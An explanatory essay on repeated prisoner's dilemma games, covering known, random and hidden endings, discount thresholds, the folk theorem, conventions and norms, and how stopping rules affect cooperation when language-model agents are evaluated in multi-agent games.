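# Repeated Games Without a Fixed End: How Learning Agents Form Stable Norms, and How to End a Multi-Agent Evaluation

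## Repeated games, ways of ending them, and norms

In a repeated game, the same agents face the same choice again and again, and each can react to what the others did before. Two farmers who pump water from one pond every morning are in such a game. Each can take a modest share or take more. Taking more gives a farmer extra water today, but the neighbour can respond by doing the same tomorrow. Suppose both know that the pond closes for good on 30 September. Neither can reward or punish the other after that last morning, so any restraint that depended on the next day disappears. If both expect the other to take more on the 30th whatever happens, they gain nothing by holding back on the 29th either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. The reasoning starts from a known last day, so it doesn't apply when the farmers don't know when the pond will close.

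Game theorists developed this reasoning for people and firms, and experimenters have tested it on human subjects since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have had language models play the same games, partly because people now consult these models about decisions that affect others. Unlike the farmers, anyone who runs such a test has to end it at some point, and what the agents believe about the ending can change the behaviour under study.

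### The prisoner's dilemma and its vocabulary

The standard model of the farmers' choice is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate (take the modest share) or defect (take more). The table gives each player's points, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

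The four payoffs are called the temptation (T = 5), the reward (R = 3), the punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). These values are traditional, and Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used them for the first experiment in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) note in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that researchers often also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns would earn each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

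In a single play, defecting is better whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Both players would do better under mutual cooperation, which gives each 3 points instead of 1, but neither can bring it about alone.

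The stage game is the single game that players repeat, and a round is one play of it. A match is one whole repeated game between the same players, and a run is the entire experiment, which may contain many matches. *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* (Rubinstein, 1979) describes a strategy in a repeated game as a sequence of rules, one for each round, which may depend on everything that happened earlier. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move.

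Two grim-trigger players cooperate in every round, and so do two tit-for-tat players, so the strategies can be told apart only after a defection. Pal and colleagues therefore questioned five language models directly instead of relying on matches. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the opening round, and 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. GPT-4o's answers amounted to grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only when the other player had just exploited it. These two models would have cooperated throughout a match with each other, so its log would not have shown that their strategies differed.

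Repeating a game adds equilibria that the stage game lacks, including cooperative ones, because strategies can include threats and promises. The folk theorem, a family of results, shows how many equilibria there are when players care enough about the future.

### Known, random, hidden and endless

How much future there is depends on the stopping rule, the procedure that decides when a match ends. With a known end, the players know in advance which round is the last, as the farmers did. With a random end, they know only the continuation probability δ, the chance that the match continues after each round. Dal Bó and Fréchette trace the random end to a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan. With a hidden end, the experimenter fixes the last round but doesn't tell the players which it is. *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (Normann and Wallace, 2011) compares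 all three in one experiment, with a high and a low continuation probability for the random end.

A few words in the instructions can change the kind of ending a game has. In ten-round games between language models, Pal and colleagues told the models in one treatment that the game would last exactly ten rounds, which is a known end, and in the other that it would last at least ten, which is a hidden end. When the end is hidden, each player has to guess it, and the experimenter usually does not know the guesses. A hidden end also protects less against backward reasoning than it seems to, because players who know an upper limit, such as 100 rounds, can reason backward from that limit.

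An endless game exists only as a model. Rubinstein called the assumption of an infinite horizon unrealistic but defended it as an approximation, because a known final game would make every earlier threat empty. Dal Bó and Fréchette likewise use "infinitely repeated" to refer to the theory researchers use to analyse a game, not to what happens in the laboratory.

A random end may not be equivalent to an endless game. Reinhard Selten and colleagues objected in 1997 that people know no experiment can last forever, so a constant chance of continuing is not credible. Someone certain that the experiment will be over by next year would recognise a last round in the final second of this year, and cooperation would unravel from there. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that the objection holds only if the person gives the experiment exactly zero probability of continuing past that point, and that a person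 still playing in that final second would have little reason to remain so certain. Their reply seems right on that narrow point, but they concede that a server crash or an earthquake could end the experiment, so a player's own estimate of δ probably differs from the announced one. They advise putting more weight on comparisons between a higher and a lower δ than on any exact value. The objection is stronger for software agents, because a step limit or a token budget can put a hard limit on the length of the match.

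### Why a chance of stopping acts like a discount

The first round is certain, the second takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. A player who would earn u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on in successive rounds can therefore expect a total of

u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …

This is also the value of an endless stream of payoffs to a player who values each round at δ times the one before, so δ can represent either the player's impatience or the chance that the game continues. With δ = 0.9 and steady cooperation at 3 points a round, the expected total is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points, and the expected length of the match is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds. The expected number of rounds left stays the same as the match goes on, so players who reach round 50 can still expect to play 10 rounds, counting that one.

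The equivalence depends on players' attitudes to risk and on how they are paid. According to *Payment schemes in random-termination experimental games*, paying for all rounds works if players are risk neutral, meaning that they value a sure 3 points the same as an even chance of 6. Paying only for the last round works under other attitudes to risk as well. Paying for one randomly drawn round does not work, because it makes players favor the present. The first round can be drawn in every match, but a late round can be drawn only in long ones.

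Random termination and discounting are equivalent in theory but can also differ in practice. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, contrast firms in a market with frequent exit, whose relationship may end, with long-lived political parties, which will meet again but care less about distant payoffs. With a random end, the discount factor δ also sets the expected number of rounds an experimenter observes. At δ = 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average and only about 13 percent of matches go beyond seven, so there are few matches in which to study a strategy whose benefits come late.

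### Learning agents and three different endings

The theory so far takes strategies as given. A learning agent's behaviour changes with experience, and this can happen in quite different ways.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. If matches always stop after round 20 and the agent can observe the round number, it can learn to defect in round 20 without being told the stopping rule.

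A language model can adapt during a repeated game without any change to its parameters, because the experimenter adds the history of play to the prompt each round. Without that history, the adaptation disappears. In their ten-round games, Pal and colleagues reminded the models of all earlier rounds, but in their first experiment the prompt gave only the previous round, so nothing earlier could affect the answer. Such an agent's beliefs about the ending come from the prompt and from what it learned about similar games in training.

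A population can also adapt without its members learning. Strategies that score well get more copies in the next generation, and weak ones die out. The game's ending affects which strategies spread only through the scores, so a strategy that defects in the last round spreads if it gains more from that defection than it loses elsewhere.

With learning agents, "end" can mean three things. A match ends when two players finish their repeated game. Learning ends when the parameters are frozen, the history is wiped or the population stops reproducing. The run ends when the experimenter closes the whole experiment. These can happen at very different times. *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games* (Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer, 2022) describes a typical laboratory experiment as several matches of random length, each with a different partner. Fréchette and Yuksel,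 for instance, had their subjects play twelve matches and then six more with different payoffs. In the sessions that used the standard random end, chance determined when each match stopped, but the session stopped after the eighteenth match.

Confusing these endings leads to mistakes. Ending each match at random does not hide the end of the run, and agents who can see that the run is nearly over might treat the last match differently, although Dal Bó and Fréchette found no evidence that people cooperate less toward the end of such sessions. A match can also have consequences after it ends. If players return to a common pool, one defection can in principle set off others until someone defects against the player who started it, so the threat of punishment outlasts the match. First-round cooperation in Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data did not depend on how experimenters re-paired people, which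 suggests that this worry matters little for human subjects. Finally, if an agent's behaviour stays flat after its developers have stopped training it, that does not show the behaviour is stable, because the agent is no longer learning.

### Convention, norm and institution

When learning agents meet often enough, their play may settle into a pattern. Descriptions of such patterns usually start from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which examines coordination problems. In these problems, agents can coordinate their actions in several ways and care much more about coordinating than about which way they choose. For example, drivers care little whether traffic keeps left or right, so long as everyone does the same.

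Lewis also gave an example from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents soon got into the habit of letting the original caller ring back while the other waited, though having the called party or the older of the two ring back would have worked just as well. The habit lasted a decade or so, until the cut-offs stopped. Each success set a precedent for the next call, and people had reason enough to follow the habit because they expected others to follow it.

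Lewis's fuller definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, makes a regularity in a recurring situation a convention when these things are true:

- Everyone conforms, and everyone expects everyone else to.
- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Everyone wants full conformity, provided that at least all but one conform.
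- Some incompatible regularity exists for which everyone would have the same conditional preference.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

The third condition excludes much of what happens in repeated games. In an example from the economist Robert Sugden, two people want the same item and follow the rule that whoever already holds it will fight and the other will give way. Neither gains by breaking the rule alone, yet the holder would be happy if the other always gave way, whether or not the rule required it. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma does not solve a coordination problem either, but Sugden argues that tit-for-tat might become a convention among people who play the game indefinitely. Multi-agent experiments need this wider definition,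 in which a convention is a regular pattern that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it.

A norm is a shared pattern of behaviour that agents expect of one another, and breaking it tends to bring punishment. Queuing is an example. Someone at the back of a long queue often wants to be at the front, but the protests that meet a queue-jumper give that person a reason to stay put. By contrast, a driver in a country that keeps right has no wish to keep left, and Lewis thought the highway patrol was not needed to enforce this. Punishment is only part of why people follow norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* reports Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people act on a norm when they prefer to conform if others do and believe that others will.

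Conventions may grow into norms. Lewis argued that once a convention holds, a person who breaks it acts against their own and everyone else's preferences, and will tend to meet with reproach or distrust. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, because rational agents could keep up a convention without ever thinking of punishing anyone. Gilbert also described a norm that few people follow, in a circle of friends where one ought to send a thank-you note after dinner but hardly anyone still does. An experimenter who observes a high rate of conformity therefore has evidence of a regularity, but needs evidence of what the agents expect of one another and how they respond to a breach to show that there is a norm.

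An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles or records that supports norms and can outlive particular members. Courts and public land registers are examples. Plain conventions can also outlast the people who began them, so survival alone does not make something an institution. Lewis imagines four campers who agree to search for firewood in different directions. Years later they have forgotten the agreement and a newcomer has replaced one of them, but each still searches in his own direction because the others keep to theirs. Property shows what an institution adds. Lewis suggests that among anarchists, property might be only a convention about who uses what. Where there is law, a squatter may have exclusive use of a field by convention and still not own it, because another claimant can call the police.

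## Working out what the ending does to incentives

### Backward induction from a known last round

Game theorists call the farmers' reasoning about the pond backward induction, because it starts from the last choice and works back to the first. The same reasoning applies to a three-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which both players know that round 3 is the last.

1. In round 3, nothing follows, so the players face an ordinary single play, in which defecting is always better. Both defect and get 1 point.
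2. In round 2, both know that round 3 will bring them 1 point whatever they do now. Adding that point to every payoff leaves the comparison as it was: defecting leads to 6 instead of 4, or 2 instead of 1. Both defect.
3. In round 1, both know that the remaining rounds will bring 2 points whatever they do now. Defecting leads to 7 instead of 5, or 3 instead of 2. Both defect.

Each player finishes with 3 points instead of the 9 they would have earned by cooperating in every round. In a 100-round match, the same steps leave each player with 100 points instead of 300.

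Backward induction finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies are in equilibrium from every point of the match onward, even from points the players never reach. This requirement excludes empty threats, such as a threat to punish someone when punishing would hurt the punisher. In the prisoner's dilemma, every equilibrium leads to defection in every round, even without this requirement. Suppose an equilibrium included cooperation. In the last round in which anyone cooperates, a cooperating player could gain at least a point by defecting instead, and could then keep defecting. That player would have received 1 point in each later round, and a defector never gets less than 1, so the player would lose nothing in those rounds. The player would therefore gain by switching, so the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

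The reasoning requires a fixed last round and common knowledge among the players of which round that is. Each must also expect the other to care only about points and to reason in the same way.

### When grim trigger can sustain cooperation

With a random end and a constant δ, the players never reach a round that they know to be the last, so backward induction has nowhere to start. Suppose both use grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating expects R/(1−δ) points. A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, because the partner never cooperates again. Cooperating is at least as good when

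R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this equilibrium threshold is (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5. A player who defects gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so defecting has no net gain if the expected number of later rounds is at least one. That number is δ/(1−δ), which is exactly 1 at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.4, a player expects 5 points from cooperating and about 5.7 from defecting. At δ = 0.9, the figures are 30 and 14.

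The expected number of rounds left never changes, so a player who cannot gain by defecting in round 1 cannot gain by defecting in round 50 either. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, because once someone has defected, mutual defection in every later round is an equilibrium.

Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that no punishment is harsher than grim trigger's. Below the threshold, therefore, no strategy can sustain steady mutual cooperation. Milder strategies need a higher δ. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once, accept one round of retaliation and return to cooperation, earning 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3. The player gains from this unless 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only when δ is at least 2/3.

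The threat of punishment must also deter both players. In *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, Maor and Solan (2014) work out when full cooperation with grim trigger can be an equilibrium even though neither player is sure of the other's discount factor. A patient player who suspects that the partner is impatient may expect the partner to defect, and so defect first. This can happen in a multi-agent evaluation when agents estimate the chance of stopping differently.

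*Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) takes another approach to uncertain patience and looks for equilibria that survive a range of discount factors. This restricts strategies that randomise. A player will randomise only between equally good actions, and if two actions are equally good at δ = 0.8 because of future payoffs, they usually won't be at 0.9. Grim trigger doesn't randomise, and with the payoffs used here it remains an equilibrium at every δ from 0.5 up.

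### Why possible does not mean likely

It is also an equilibrium, at every δ, for both players to always defect. A player deciding whether to cooperate must therefore consider how likely the partner is to cooperate. A simple way to study this is to allow only two strategies, grim trigger and always defect. The expected totals are as follows.

| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
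|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | R/(1−δ) | S + δP/(1−δ) |
| **Always defect** | T + δP/(1−δ) | P/(1−δ) |

Against a constant defector, grim trigger loses P−S, or 1 point, because it cooperates in the first round and then stops. Against another grim-trigger player, it gains the difference between the two entries in the left column. If the partner is equally likely to use either strategy, grim trigger is the better reply when the gain is at least as large as the loss, which happens when

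δ ≥ (T+P−S−R)/(T−S).

With the usual payoffs, this threshold is (5+1−0−3)/5 = 0.6. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant at or above 0.6, using a term that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced for choosing between equilibria. Between 0.5 and 0.6, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium, but a player who has no idea which strategy the partner uses does better by defecting.

The same table shows how confident a player must be, at any δ, that its partner uses grim trigger. If the player assigns this probability p, cooperating is worthwhile when p times the gain is at least (1−p) times the loss. For these payoffs, p must be at least (1−δ)/(3δ−1).

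| δ | Grim trigger against grim trigger | Always defect against grim trigger | Gain from cooperating | Lowest sufficient p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 1/7 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 16 | 1/17 |

At δ = 0.5, a player must be certain that the partner will cooperate to justify cooperating. At 0.9, a chance of about 6 percent is enough, because the player risks 1 point to gain 16. Raising δ from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore greatly reduces the confidence a player needs in the partner, even though cooperation can already be sustained at 0.6. An evaluator who wants to give cooperation a fair chance should choose a δ well above both thresholds. A δ near 0.6 is better for studying how agents handle doubt about each other.

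The two thresholds can be far apart. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) used T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 and varied the reward for mutual cooperation.

| Reward R | Cooperation is an equilibrium from | Cooperation is risk dominant from |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | δ = 0.72 | δ = 0.82 |
| 40 | δ = 0.40 | δ = 0.61 |
| 48 | δ = 0.08 | δ = 0.39 |

With R = 40 and δ = 0.5, cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant. Human subjects cooperate more on average when cooperation is both, but even then they sometimes settle on defection.

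The equilibrium threshold also does not depend on the sucker's payoff, S. If S falls from 0 to −3 in the standard game, the equilibrium threshold stays at 0.5, but the risk-dominance threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Designers who check only the equilibrium threshold could make a trusting first move very risky without noticing.

Spagnolo and Blonski, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, found that cooperative equilibria are risk dominated for a significant share of the possible payoffs and discount factors. One of their examples is collusion between two firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels, in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, started from axioms for choosing between equilibria and also derived a discount factor threshold for cooperation strictly above the usual one.

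Comparing only two strategies leaves out a great deal, but replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat would give the same risk-dominance threshold, because tit-for-tat also cooperates once against a constant defector and then defects. Communication matters more than the choice between these two strategies. For players who can talk before choosing their strategies, *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a critical discount factor whose predictions differ from those of both thresholds. So 0.6 may be the wrong benchmark for language-model agents that exchange messages before the first round.

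### What the folk theorem permits

Cooperation and permanent defection are only two of the many equilibria of a long repeated game. The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s before anyone had published it. It has three conditions, which are easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma:

- The average payoffs must be feasible, meaning that the players can produce them through some mixture of the stage game's outcomes. An average of 4 points each is not feasible, because no outcome gives the two players more than 6 points together.
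- The payoffs must be individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least what they can secure whatever the others do. A player who always defects secures 1 point a round. The usual version for discounted games requires strictly more than this.
- The players must be patient enough, meaning that δ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the payoffs.

For any pair of average payoffs that meets the first two conditions, some equilibrium produces it if δ is high enough. The players follow an agreed pattern, and anyone who departs from it faces a punishment that outweighs the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is enough of a punishment. In other games, punishing may lower the punishers' own payoffs, so they need a reason to go through with it. Proofs for three or more players usually add a technical condition that makes it possible to reward players for punishing.

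The theorem permits unfair patterns as well as fair ones. Suppose Ann and Ben both cooperate for two rounds, then Ann cooperates while Ben defects, and they keep repeating this cycle. Ann averages 2 points a round and Ben about 3.7. If either breaks the pattern, both defect from then on. Ann is most tempted to defect in the round just before Ben's defection. At δ = 0.75, she expects about 8.1 points from keeping to the pattern and 8 from breaking it, so she keeps to it.

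The theorem's main limitation is that it allows so many equilibria. At δ = 0.9, equal cooperation, Ben's exploitation of Ann and permanent defection are all equilibria, so an evaluator cannot use the theorem to predict which one will occur. If two agents defect throughout such a match, that alone does not show that they reasoned badly. A stable pattern also does not show that the agents are doing well, since Ben's exploitation of Ann is stable too. The theorem does not explain how players settle on one equilibrium.

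Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) extend the folk theorem in *Who Is Really Playing?* to a setting that resembles many deployments of language models. A few AI systems each instruct a large population of clients, who meet at random and play a game. Each system sees the actions in its own clients' games but not which system advised their opponents. Shaki and colleagues prove that, when the game repeats, an ε-equilibrium can still produce any feasible payoffs that give each system strictly more than it can secure alone. In an ε-equilibrium, no system can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its instructions.

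They also show that shared advice can produce cooperation without any repetition. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −5. One system advises 90 percent of the clients in each role, and another advises the rest. In the only equilibrium, the large system tells all its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet one another, and the small system tells all its clients to defect. The large system's clients average −2.3 and the small system's clients average −0.4.

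The result assumes that each system maximises its clients' total payoff, but Shaki and colleagues say today's models are typically optimised for individual users. It still gives evaluators reason to be cautious when every agent in a test runs on the same model. If the copies act as one strategist, they may cooperate regardless of the chance of another round, and evaluators would then learn little from changing the stopping rule.

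### A random end with a known maximum

A random end removes the last round from the players' reasoning only if the match has no maximum length that everyone knows. Suppose the players know that the software picks the length of each match from 7 to 15 rounds, with all nine lengths equally likely. A player who has finished round 7 knows that eight of the nine possible lengths include another round. After round 8, seven of the remaining eight do, and so on.

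| After round | 1–6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of another round** | 1 | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

Grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation here, even though the average length is 11 rounds and the chance of continuing never falls below 0.5 until round 15. The 0.5 threshold assumes the same δ after every round, with cooperation still to lose in each later one. Here, players who reach round 15 know it is the last and defect. In round 14 there is an even chance of another round, but both players will defect in it whatever they do now, so cooperating in round 14 gains nothing. The same reasoning applies to round 13 and every earlier round.

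Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had to correct one of their own evaluations on this point. Their first release described this same draw from 7 to 15 rounds, with an upper limit known to the players, and compared the models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. They later found from the records that every match had run for 15 rounds and that the prompts had shown only the current round number, so the models didn't know when the match would end. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison, because conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium when players don't know the horizon and think it likely enough that the game will continue.

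In theory, even a very distant limit is enough to unravel cooperation. *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (2012) describes the problem for protocols in which self-interested parties exchange messages over many rounds and rely on encryption to keep them honest. After enough rounds, even a party with limited computing power could break the encryption. If everyone knows which round that is, nobody has a reason to follow the protocol in that round or, by backward induction, in any earlier one.

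In practice, how far away the limit is should matter a great deal. If matches have δ = 0.9 and a limit of 100 rounds, only about one in 34,000 reaches round 100. Against a grim-trigger partner, the best departure from grim trigger is to defect in round 100, which adds about 0.00006 points to an expected total of almost 30. In the match of 7 to 15 rounds, the best departure adds about 0.22 points to an expected 33. Either gain is enough to start the unravelling if players respond to any advantage, but players who ignore a gain of 0.00006 points can keep cooperating in an ε-equilibrium.

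### Why a finite game need not unravel

People often cooperate in the early rounds of a finite game. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that, contrary to what backward induction predicts, how much they cooperate depends on the game's parameters. Theorists have found several conditions under which such cooperation is rational.

#### Several equilibria in the stage game

Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that a finitely repeated game can support many outcomes if its stage game has more than one equilibrium. The players can agree to end on a good equilibrium if everyone has behaved well and on a bad one otherwise. Both endings are credible because no player gains by deviating from either alone.

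Suppose the prisoner's dilemma has a third action, "share", which gives each player 2 points if both choose it and gives neither player anything if only one does. Mutual sharing and mutual defection are then both equilibria. In a ten-round match, the players can cooperate for seven rounds and share for the last three, with any defection leading to mutual defection until the end. A player who defects in round 7 gains 2 points in that round but loses 1 point in each of the last three. Defecting earlier loses even more. Longer matches still need only three rounds of sharing, so the average payoff approaches that of full cooperation as the match gets longer.

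This isn't possible in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma because it has only one stage-game equilibrium. An evaluator who adds actions to it, such as trading, leaving or fining another agent, should therefore work out the equilibria of the new stage game before predicting how a known end will affect play. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) addresses a more basic question than Benoit and Krishna did, giving a necessary and sufficient condition for play to depart from the stage-game equilibria at all.

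#### Doubt about the other player

Backward induction also requires each player to be sure that the other maximises points and will defect at the end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that incomplete information about a player's options, motives or behaviour can make cooperation rational in a finite game.

A little doubt about whether the partner will always defect can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a player thinks that the partner uses tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. In a ten-round match, the player could cooperate until the partner defects, and defect in round 10 regardless. Against tit-for-tat, this plan earns 32 points, compared with 14 from constant defection. Against a constant defector, it earns 9 instead of 10. The cooperative plan is therefore better when 18q > 1−q, which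 means q must exceed 1/19, or about 5 percent. In a two-round match, q would have to exceed 1/3.

A partner who does not use tit-for-tat now has a reason to act as if they did. Once they defect, the other player learns that they were imitating it and stops cooperating, so they do better by keeping up the imitation until the end is close. Players therefore cooperate in the early rounds, and cooperation collapses near the end. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, this pattern requires a long enough match or a high enough chance of meeting a tit-for-tat partner, along with some conditions on the payoffs. Agents are likely to be unsure whether an unfamiliar model uses tit-for-tat, but may be less unsure when they know they are playing copies of themselves.

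#### An end that is not common knowledge

Each backward step requires the players to know more about each other. To defect in the second-to-last round, a player must know which round is last and expect the other to defect in it. To defect a round earlier, the player must also expect the other to have reasoned this way, and so on. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games when the Number of Stages is Not Commonly Known*, proved that a tiny departure from this shared knowledge can be enough to allow cooperation. In his model, the players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin, and with probability close to 1 they know it exactly. They can even know that they all know it, through a number of levels that grows with the length of the match. Equilibria can still come close to any feasible and individually rational outcome.

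*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive even when these deadlines are so strongly correlated that the ending is arbitrarily close to common knowledge. Salmi's main example is collaboration between partners before their partnership dissolves.

These results affect how an evaluator should announce a known end. If each agent's private prompt says "this match has 20 rounds", every agent knows the length but can't be sure what the others were told. A public message to all the agents comes closer to the common knowledge that backward induction requires.

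#### Limits on complexity

Players may also be unable to carry out the strategy that starts the unravelling. Neyman's *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1985) rests on this idea and treats each strategy as a machine that moves between a limited number of internal states. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. A machine that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the hundredth has to count the rounds, which takes at least 100 states if the other player always cooperates.

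If neither player can use more than 99 states, neither can wait until round 100 to defect for the first time. Defecting in round 99 gains 2 points but loses 2 in the last round, so it brings no advantage, and defecting earlier is worse. Two grim-trigger players are therefore in equilibrium even though the end is fixed. The argument fails if the software counts the rounds for them, because even an agent with a very short memory can defect in the last round if its prompt reads "round 100 of 100".

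#### Cooperation that lasts for a while

A population of evolving strategies may take a long time to reach the equilibrium that backward induction predicts. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, re-examined a simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in which cooperative strategies did well. Nachbar traced their success to Axelrod's restrictions on the available strategies, which had removed the equilibrium in which everyone defects. In new simulations that kept the finite game's equilibria, exploitation eventually wiped out cooperation, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. An experimenter who stopped a run during one of those periods could easily mistake the cooperation for a stable outcome.

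## Choosing between a known, a random and a hidden end

An evaluator first has to decide what to tell the agents about the ending. A known end lets the evaluator observe how the agents behave as the last round approaches. With a random end, another round is always possible, so the agents always have future payoffs to lose. A hidden end is the easiest to run but the hardest to interpret, because the agents make their own guesses about when the game will end. Most of the evidence comparing these endings comes from students playing for small sums of money.

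### The first random endings

In Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment with random stopping, cooperation rose modestly as another round became more likely. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), reports that 19 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 0.105, about 30 percent when it was 0.5, and 36 percent when it was 0.895. In Roth and Murnighan's second experiment, published in 1983, the figures were 18, 37 and 29 percent, so cooperation was lower at the highest chance than at the middle one.

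Both experiments had flaws. Subjects played against the experimenter, who followed tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and their pay was not proportional to the points they earned. Murnighan and Roth did ask subjects how likely they thought at least two more rounds were, a check that many later experimenters left out. The answers rose strongly with the announced probability.

Even with better pay and real partners, raising δ would have made matches longer as well as making future punishment more important. If people cooperate more in longer games, cooperation would rise with δ even if nobody were thinking about punishment.

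### Random and known ends of equal expected length

Dal Bó separated the two explanations by comparing random ends with known ends of the same expected length. The subjects were 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round, and the match continued with probability 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, subjects knew that each match would last exactly one, two or four rounds, which are the expected lengths at those three probabilities.

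Each subject played up to ten paid matches under each condition. No two subjects met twice, and the pairings prevented a choice in one match from affecting any later partner's behaviour. The table gives the percentage of subjects who cooperated, from the fourth match onward.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round, random-end sessions | 9.2 | | | |
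| Single round, known-end sessions | 10.3 | | | |
| Random end, δ = 1/2 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Known end, two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | | |
| Random end, δ = 3/4 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Known end, four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |

People cooperated three times as often in the fourth round of a random-end match as in the last round of a four-round match, where they cooperated about as rarely as in a single-round game. Cooperation was already higher in random-end matches in round 1, when subjects in both conditions could expect four rounds in total, so length can't explain the whole effect. It probably explains some of it, since more than a third of subjects opened a four-round match by cooperating, compared with a tenth in single-round games.

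Dal Bó ran an additional experiment to test whether subjects cooperated more under a random end because they overestimated how long the matches would last. In that experiment, 92.7 percent of the estimates were correct or too low.

People also responded to the payoffs. Dal Bó used two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the thresholds for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium were δ values of about 0.54 and 0.45. At δ = 1/2, it was therefore an equilibrium only in the second version. Both players cooperated in 3.2 percent of rounds in the first version and 18.8 percent in the second. Even the higher figure is low, likely because the risk-dominance threshold is 0.67 in both versions, well above 1/2.

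The order of the conditions also affected cooperation. Subjects cooperated 15 percent of the time at δ = 1/2 if they had just played single-round games, and 38 percent of the time if they had just played at δ = 3/4. An evaluator who tests several endings on the same learning agents should vary the order or start each condition with fresh agents.

### What changes with experience

The gap between the two endings widened as Dal Bó's subjects gained experience. Over all rounds, cooperation in four-round matches fell from 32 percent in the first match to 16 percent in the seventh, while in matches with a random end (δ = 3/4) it rose from 40 to 44 percent. An experimenter who ran only one match per subject would have found a much smaller gap.

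The final 2018 version of Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey covers 141 sessions with 2,415 participants. According to Mengel and colleagues, one of its main results is that cooperation depends heavily on how confident a player must be in the partner before cooperating is worthwhile. This threshold is the lowest sufficient p from the grim-trigger calculation.

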